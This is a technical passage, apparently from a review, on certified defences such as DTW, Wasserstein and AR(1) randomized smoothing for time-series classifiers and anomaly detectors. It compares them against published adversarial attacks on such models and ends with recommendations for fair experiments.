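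| UCR-2 | 0.886 | 0.842 | 0.022 | 39% |

Smoothing improved detection on three datasets and harmed it on five. The credit-card detector is useless, but it has the largest mean radius and the highest share of certified windows because neither measure depends on whether the prediction is correct.

More noise produced larger radii and, beyond a point, worse detection. On UCR-1, raising σ from 0.5 to 2 increased the mean radius from 0.177 to 0.541 and lowered the F1-score from 0.949 to 0.821. On SMD, the same change cut the F1-score from 0.624 to 0.315.

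On SMD, lengthening the window from 10 to 200 steps raised the original detector's F1-score from 0.571 to 0.681 but lowered the smoothed detector's from 0.671 to 0.440. Allowing more warping weakened the guarantee, as the formula for R implies. For 200-step windows, the share with a non-zero radius fell from 49% to 33% when the DTW window grew from two steps to ten.

The paper's main comparison tests COUTA against an attack limited to a DTW distance of 1.0. The F1-scores were:

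| Dataset | Original, no attack | Original, attacked | ℓ₂-certified defence, attacked | DTW-certified defence, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| SMD | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| NIPS-TS-WATER | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

The DTW-certified defence does best on all four datasets, beating the ℓ₂-certified defence by 18.7 points on UCR-1. This lead cannot come from the DTW certificate, because the conversion only calculates a radius after the detector has produced its output. The denoising step is a more likely cause, perhaps together with the use of the median score. The attack size is also several times the mean certified radius on each dataset, so the results measure robustness to one attack and do not test the guarantee. Adding the same denoiser to the ℓ₂-certified defence would make the comparison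 fairer.

### Wasserstein smoothing

Wasserstein distance also allows for movement in time. It treats each series as one unit of mass spread over the time steps and measures the work needed to turn one series into the other, where work is mass times the number of steps moved. Moving a lone spike by one step gives a distance of 1, and moving it by three steps gives 3, whereas the ℓ₂ distance is the same in both cases. The DTW distance would be 0 for either move if the window allowed it and the spike stayed away from the ends.

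*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (Wang, Xiong and Lou, 2023) presents an attack bounded in Wasserstein distance and tests a certified defence against it on heart traces from the UCR archive. The attack repeatedly alters the series to increase the classifier's error, limits the change at each time step, and then pulls the series back to within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the original. At its most successful settings, it changed the predicted label for 100% of traces in ECG5000, 74% in ECGFiveDays and 62% in ECG200.

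The defence is Wasserstein smoothing, which Levine and Feizi designed for images. It adds noise to the movement of mass. In a time series, this movement reduces to one number for each boundary between neighbouring steps, the net mass that crosses it. The Wasserstein distance is the sum of the absolute values of these numbers, so an existing certificate for such sums applies. The defence draws independent noise for each boundary from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian.

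The resulting noise on the series is autocorrelated, with a correlation of −0.5 between neighbouring values, because mass that leaves one step enters the next. Most of the noise is therefore in fast oscillations, whereas AR(1) noise with φ = 0.9 is mostly in slow ones. Compared with independent noise of the same variance, this autocorrelated noise has 27% as much power at the heartbeat's frequency in the belt recording and less than 1% as much at the breathing frequency. A classifier could recognise both waves more easily, but the certificate covers a different set of perturbations.

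If p is the average score of the top label under this noise, the certified Wasserstein radius is

(σ / 2√2) ln( p / (1 − p) ).

Wang and colleagues averaged the scores over 100 draws. At σ = 0.01, certified accuracy reached 100% only for radii below 0.01, then fell as the radius grew to 0.1. The 100% probably refers to a subset of the traces, since no original classifier was more than 99.3% accurate. If all 100 draws gave the same label, they would support a radius of only 0.009 at a failure rate of 0.1%, so larger radii depend on treating the average score as exact.

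Wang and colleagues also applied the defence, at σ = 0.1, to altered traces that had already fooled the original classifier. It recovered some correct labels when the attack was small, but the benefit shrank as the attack grew and levelled off at a low value beyond a distance of 0.06. Altered traces at that distance still looked almost identical to the originals. When the attack could change individual steps by up to 0.2, the benefit was very small at every distance. The attack targeted the unsmoothed classifier, so an attack designed for the smoothed classifier could do more damage.

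The size of the noise may explain the weak results. The theorem requires each series to be non-negative and to sum to one, so the 96 values in an ECG200 trace average about 0.01. At σ = 0.1, the noise at each step has a standard deviation of about 0.14, almost 14 times that average.

The same requirement limits what the guarantee covers. A z-normalised series has negative values and sums to zero, so the developer must shift it up and rescale it, which can erase a change in overall volume. An added spike changes the total, so rescaling alters every other value. Realistic delays are also too large for the certificate. When the belt recording is shifted to be non-negative and scaled to sum to one, a one-step delay moves it a Wasserstein distance of about 0.54, nine times the distance at which the defence stopped helping on the heart traces.

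## Which attacks the reshaped guarantee covers

A developer who smooths over delays or volume decides in advance which kind of change to protect against. Choosing autocorrelated noise relies more on a guess about how attackers will behave, because it extends the guarantee against slow perturbations and reduces it against fast ones. Published attacks on time series include both kinds. For AR(1) noise, a single property of a perturbation determines whether the guarantee against it grows or shrinks.

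### A test for any perturbation

The lag-one autocorrelation of a perturbation δ, calculated here without subtracting its mean, is

ρ = Σ δ_t δ_{t+1} / Σ δ_t².

A constant offset has ρ close to 1, a spike at one step has ρ = 0, and a wave that reverses at every step has ρ close to −1. Apart from a small correction for the two ends of the series, the Mahalanobis distance under AR(1) noise is

(‖δ‖/σ) √( (1 + φ² − 2φρ) / (1 − φ²) ).

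Under independent noise it is ‖δ‖/σ. At equal σ and equal p_A, the AR(1) guarantee therefore extends further than the independent one only when ρ is greater than φ. For φ = 0.9, the reach relative to independent noise is:

| ρ of the perturbation | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reach | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

A temporary level shift that lasts k steps has ρ = (k − 1)/k, so AR(1) noise covers it better than independent noise only if it lasts more than ten steps. When the shift is short, the fast components of the jumps at its two ends dominate.

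### Ordinary gradient attacks

The first attacks on time-series classifiers came from image recognition. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019) gives an example in which a small perturbation made a network classify the spectrum of Robusta coffee beans as Arabica. The simplest of these attacks, FGSM, shifts the value at every time step by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever increases the model's error.

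A sign-based attack produces flat stretches at +ε and −ε. If the sign reverses once every m steps on average, ρ is about 1 − 2/m, and AR(1) noise with φ = 0.9 covers the perturbation better than independent noise only if m is greater than 20. *SWAP* (2023) reports sawtooth patterns with very sharp peaks, while Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, describe square waves with abrupt level shifts. Both descriptions fit a sign-based attack, since the gradient may change sign often on one recording and rarely on another.

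An experiment on radio signals gives a rough measurement of the spectrum of attacks. In *Dual-Domain Constraints*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025) attacked a modulation classifier with perturbations that had 1% of the signal's power, then passed the altered signals through a filter that kept 135 of 200 kilohertz. A perturbation with a flat spectrum would keep 67.5% of its power. Perturbations from the four ordinary attacks kept between 69% and 75%, measured relative to the signal. If their power was spread evenly on each side of the filter's cut-off, their ρ was at most about 0.1. At equal p_A, AR(1) noise with φ = 0.9 would cover such perturbations only about a third as far as independent noise.

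### Attacks made smooth to avoid notice

Jagged perturbations are easy to see on a smooth recording, so some attackers suppress them. Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Time series adversarial attacks*, added a penalty on the sum of the absolute one-step changes in the perturbation. They compared their attack with others on 128 UCR datasets by averaging

(x_{t−1} − 2x_t + x_{t+1})²

over each perturbed series. This number is zero for a straight line and grows with roughness. The penalised attack produced the smoothest series on average and BIM, a repeated version of FGSM, the roughest. The measure also grows with the square of a perturbation's size, so a small jagged perturbation can score as smoother than a large gentle one. Nor does the penalty rule out jumps, because one change of 1 costs the same as ten changes of 0.1.

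The smoothness penalty made the attack less effective. Without it, the attack fooled the network more often on almost every dataset, and on two datasets that Pialla and colleagues examined closely, a stronger penalty meant fewer successes. But the smooth attack was harder to detect. A small network trained to separate original from attacked series was right 54.5% of the time for the smooth attack and 62.0% for BIM, compared with 50% for guessing.

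Ordinary defences may also work well against smooth attacks. After adversarial training on these perturbations, the same attack failed on every test series in 72 of the 128 datasets, though this result covers only the attack used in training.

Heart traces give the clearest evidence that smooth attacks can work. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes a smooth attack that changed a network's diagnosis for 74% of the test traces it had classified correctly. Two clinicians shown pairs of traces picked out the altered one 95% of the time for an ordinary gradient attack and 62% of the time for the smooth one. *ECGadv* (2019) reports a 99.9% success rate for attacks that used a smoothness measure, so smoothness need not lower an attack's success rate much.

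Han and colleagues' attack averages an adjustable series over five bell-shaped windows, from 5 to 19 steps wide. If that series were white noise, the resulting perturbation would have ρ ≈ 0.95. At equal p_A, AR(1) noise with φ = 0.9 would then cover perturbations of this shape up to about 1.4 times as large as independent noise would. The attack optimises the series, so the real ρ could be higher or lower.

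Han and colleagues also added random noise to their perturbations and smoothed the result. This still produced misclassified traces for 87.6% of the recordings they had successfully attacked. After smoothing, the added noise had a standard deviation of about 1.5, while the perturbation could reach 10 on the same scale. A vote over copies with such weak autocorrelated noise would probably return the attacker's label, so the noise used in randomized smoothing has to be much larger to help.

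### Attacks pushed to high frequencies

In *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) moved perturbations in the opposite direction, toward higher frequencies, by penalising their slow components. In tests of five networks on the UCR archive, the attack succeeded as often as before with perturbations 30% to 44% smaller. On InceptionTime, the average ℓ₂ size of successful perturbations fell from 1.06 to 0.74, while the success rate stayed at about 74%. A plain penalty on size reduced the average only to 0.94, so the shift in frequency seems to explain much of the reduction.

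They also tested two defences. Adding white noise to the inputs lowered attack success against InceptionTime to 67% and raised the average size of successful perturbations to 1.02. Gaussian filtering lowered success to 70% but reduced their average size to 0.62. Independent noise was therefore the better of the two defences against fast perturbations in this experiment, which did not test certificates or autocorrelated noise.

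The attack by Gu and colleagues removes every component of the perturbation with a period longer than eight steps. AR(1) noise with φ = 0.9 helps only against periods above 14 steps, so at equal p_A it weakens the guarantee at every frequency this attack keeps. Removing the longer periods did not make the attack less successful in a test on heart traces, where it fooled InceptionTime 82.6% of the time with the restriction and 82.5% without it.

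The two groups disagree about what people notice, which matters to an attacker only when someone inspects the recordings. Gu and colleagues argue that slow level shifts stand out more than fast oscillations. *Fre-CW* (2025), which deals with attacks on forecasts, warns that high-frequency changes can expose an attack by breaking a series' natural smoothness. Both could be right, because jagged changes are harder to see in a noisy recording, while drift is harder to see in a smooth one. Only Han and colleagues tested the question with human readers, who found smooth perturbations harder to spot on heart traces.

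Ordinary networks thus appear easier to fool with fast perturbations than with slow ones. Training on AR(1) noise may not fix this weakness, because the noisy copies contain little fast noise.

### Limits set by sensors and channels

An attacker who interferes with a measurement may be unable to use fast perturbations, even if they would prefer to, because the perturbation has to pass through the sensor, its filters and sometimes a radio link. *ECGadv* notes that heart monitors filter their input, which may weaken an injected perturbation, and that the attacker rarely knows exactly when a recording starts. Uncertain timing also favours slow perturbations, since a delay of a few steps can invert a fast wave but barely changes a slow one.

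In the radio experiment, the four ordinary attacks fooled the classifier 92% to 98% of the time without the filter and 41% to 45% with it. But when Wen and colleagues confined the perturbation to the frequencies that the filter lets through, the filter reduced the success rate only from 93% to 90%. The rate stayed at about 88% or above for four types of filter and three bandwidths.

This filter is still far too wide for AR(1) noise to improve the guarantee, which has to cover the fastest wave the channel allows, even if typical attacks are slower. The filter lets through waves with a period of about three samples, but the guarantee only starts to improve at a period of 14. Removing all waves with shorter periods would mean narrowing the band from 135 to about 29 kilohertz, which would also remove most of the radio signal.

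Attacks tested on real equipment have had modest effects. In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021), perturbations injected during measurement added three to five false abnormal heartbeats, averaged over ten trials. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs* (2023) notes that transmission through the air changes a perturbation before it reaches the classifier. An attacker who can edit the stored recording faces none of these limits.

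Many attacks also limit the change at each time step instead of the total ℓ₂ size. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) uses such a limit on signals from a particle accelerator. Perturbing one short stretch of a recording changed the predicted class over a run of overlapping windows. This kind of limit still allows perturbations that switch sign at every step, which AR(1) noise protects against least.

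### Three yardsticks

Comparing two noise designs requires a common measure of protection. Neither a Mahalanobis radius nor a DTW radius is comparable with an ℓ₂ radius. Giving both designs the same σ at every step does not make their protection equal. AR(1) noise with φ = 0.9 and σ = 1 has the same variance as independent noise with σ = 1, but for a given vote its certified region has the volume that independent noise certifies at σ = 0.44. The largest ℓ₂ ball inside that region is the size that independent noise certifies at σ = 0.23.

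The strictest measure of the guarantee is the largest ℓ₂ ball that fits inside the certified region, which has radius r√λ_min. This measure suits a threat model that allows any perturbation up to a given ℓ₂ size.

Volume, which Eiras and colleagues use in ANCER, gives credit for every direction. It is easier to read as the radius of a ball with the same volume,

r (det Σ)^(1/2T).

A ball with the same volume as the certified region has a radius of r times the geometric mean of the noise's standard deviations along its eigenvectors. For long AR(1) noise, that mean is σ√(1 − φ²), the standard deviation of the fresh noise added at each step. At equal variance and equal p_A, correlation always reduces both the region's volume and the largest ball that fits inside it. Volume also doesn't depend on what attackers do, so a region can have a large volume because it extends far in directions that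 no attacker would use.

Certified accuracy on a stated threat model avoids this problem because it counts a correctly labelled test series only if the certified region contains every perturbation in the threat model. The hard part is then justifying the threat model. Erdemir and colleagues could justify theirs for one kind of Windows malware because experts knew that attacks which pad a file with extra bytes affect only three groups of features. A claim that attacks on a sensor vary slowly needs similar support, such as a filter that the attacker cannot bypass.

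### One comparison, three verdicts

Suppose that for one input, independent noise gives p_A = 0.80 and AR(1) noise with φ = 0.9 gives p_A = 0.99. Both have unit variance per step, and p_B = 1 − p_A. The gap r is then 0.84 for independent noise and 2.33 for AR(1) noise. For a long series, the results are:

| Yardstick | Independent noise | AR(1) noise | p_A at which AR(1) noise draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
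| Largest ordinary ball | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.9999 |
| Radius of a ball with equal volume | 0.84 | 1.01 | 0.973 |
| Reach against the slowest perturbations | 0.84 | 10.1 | 0.58 |

Independent noise does better on the ball, and AR(1) noise does better on the other two rows. AR(1) noise has only a small lead in the second row, but volume multiplies the reach over all directions, so for a series of 100 steps the AR(1) region has nearly 300 million times the volume of the independent-noise region. A perturbation of size 0.6 can still fall outside the AR(1) region.

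Under the third yardstick, the verdict changes with the threat model. These are the largest ℓ₂ sizes at which each design certifies the same input, for 100 steps:

| Perturbations in the threat model | Independent noise | AR(1) noise |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| A spike at one step | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Any with ρ of at least 0.95 | 0.84 | 3.2 |
| Waves with periods of 50 steps or more | 0.84 | 6.5 |
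| A constant offset | 0.84 | 9.3 |

If the threat model allows any perturbation up to size 0.7, the input counts towards certified accuracy only with independent noise. If it allows constant offsets up to size 3, the input counts only with AR(1) noise. If the limit is 0.5 in either threat model, the input counts with both kinds of noise.

The assumed rise in p_A also favors AR(1) noise. With two known signals and the best classifier for each noise, p_A rises from 0.80 to 0.99 only if the difference between the signals has ρ ≈ 0.2, as a wave that repeats every 4.6 steps does. A difference at the belt recording's heartbeat frequency, which repeats every 8.3 steps, would raise p_A only to 0.91. The ball's radius would then be 0.31 and the volume-equivalent radius 0.59, both smaller than with independent noise. Only the reach in slow directions would still be larger, at 5.9 for the slowest.

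### Controls for a fair experiment

An experiment comparing the two kinds of noise on trained networks should retrain the base classifier under each. Otherwise it measures how well one network classifies under noise it was not trained on. Also testing each network under both kinds of noise would separate the effect of training from that of the certificate.

Each design also needs to be tested at a range of noise levels, because no single σ makes the designs comparable. Schuchardt and colleagues judge one method better than another if it offers both higher accuracy and stronger guarantees. The same standard works here if researchers plot accuracy and guarantee strength for every noise level they tried.

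Researchers should fix Σ before looking at the test set by choosing φ and σ on separate validation data. Trying ten values of φ on each test series and keeping the largest radius could raise a 0.1% failure rate to 1%. It would also make the noise depend on the input, which would invalidate the proof.

The number of noisy copies must also be the same for both kinds of noise, and large enough to make the required gap possible. In the worked example, AR(1) noise needs a gap of 3.67 to match the ball from independent noise. A vote of 1,000 copies cannot produce a gap that large, so the test would favour independent noise regardless of how well the networks performed. A nearly unanimous vote of 100,000 copies could.

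The number of noisy copies a smoothed classifier votes over affects attacks as well as certificates. In *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) ran three attacks that use only the predicted label against smoothed image classifiers. The attacks did worse when the classifier used fewer copies, because the vote near the decision boundary became more random and disrupted their search. A design tested with fewer copies could therefore look more robust because of the number of copies rather than its noise.

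Every results table should include a classifier that always returns the most common label. This baseline would have shown that the average radii on ChlorineConcentration were misleading.

The attacks should also target the directions where each guarantee is weakest. For AR(1) noise, they should search among the fastest oscillations as well as among all perturbations of the same ℓ₂ size. They should use gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input, so that the search targets the smoothed classifier. A generic attack may succeed only with perturbations far larger than the certified limit. Maho and colleagues found that theirs needed perturbations at least 30 times as large as the certified radii, so failed attacks at smaller sizes could not show whether a guarantee was tight or loose.
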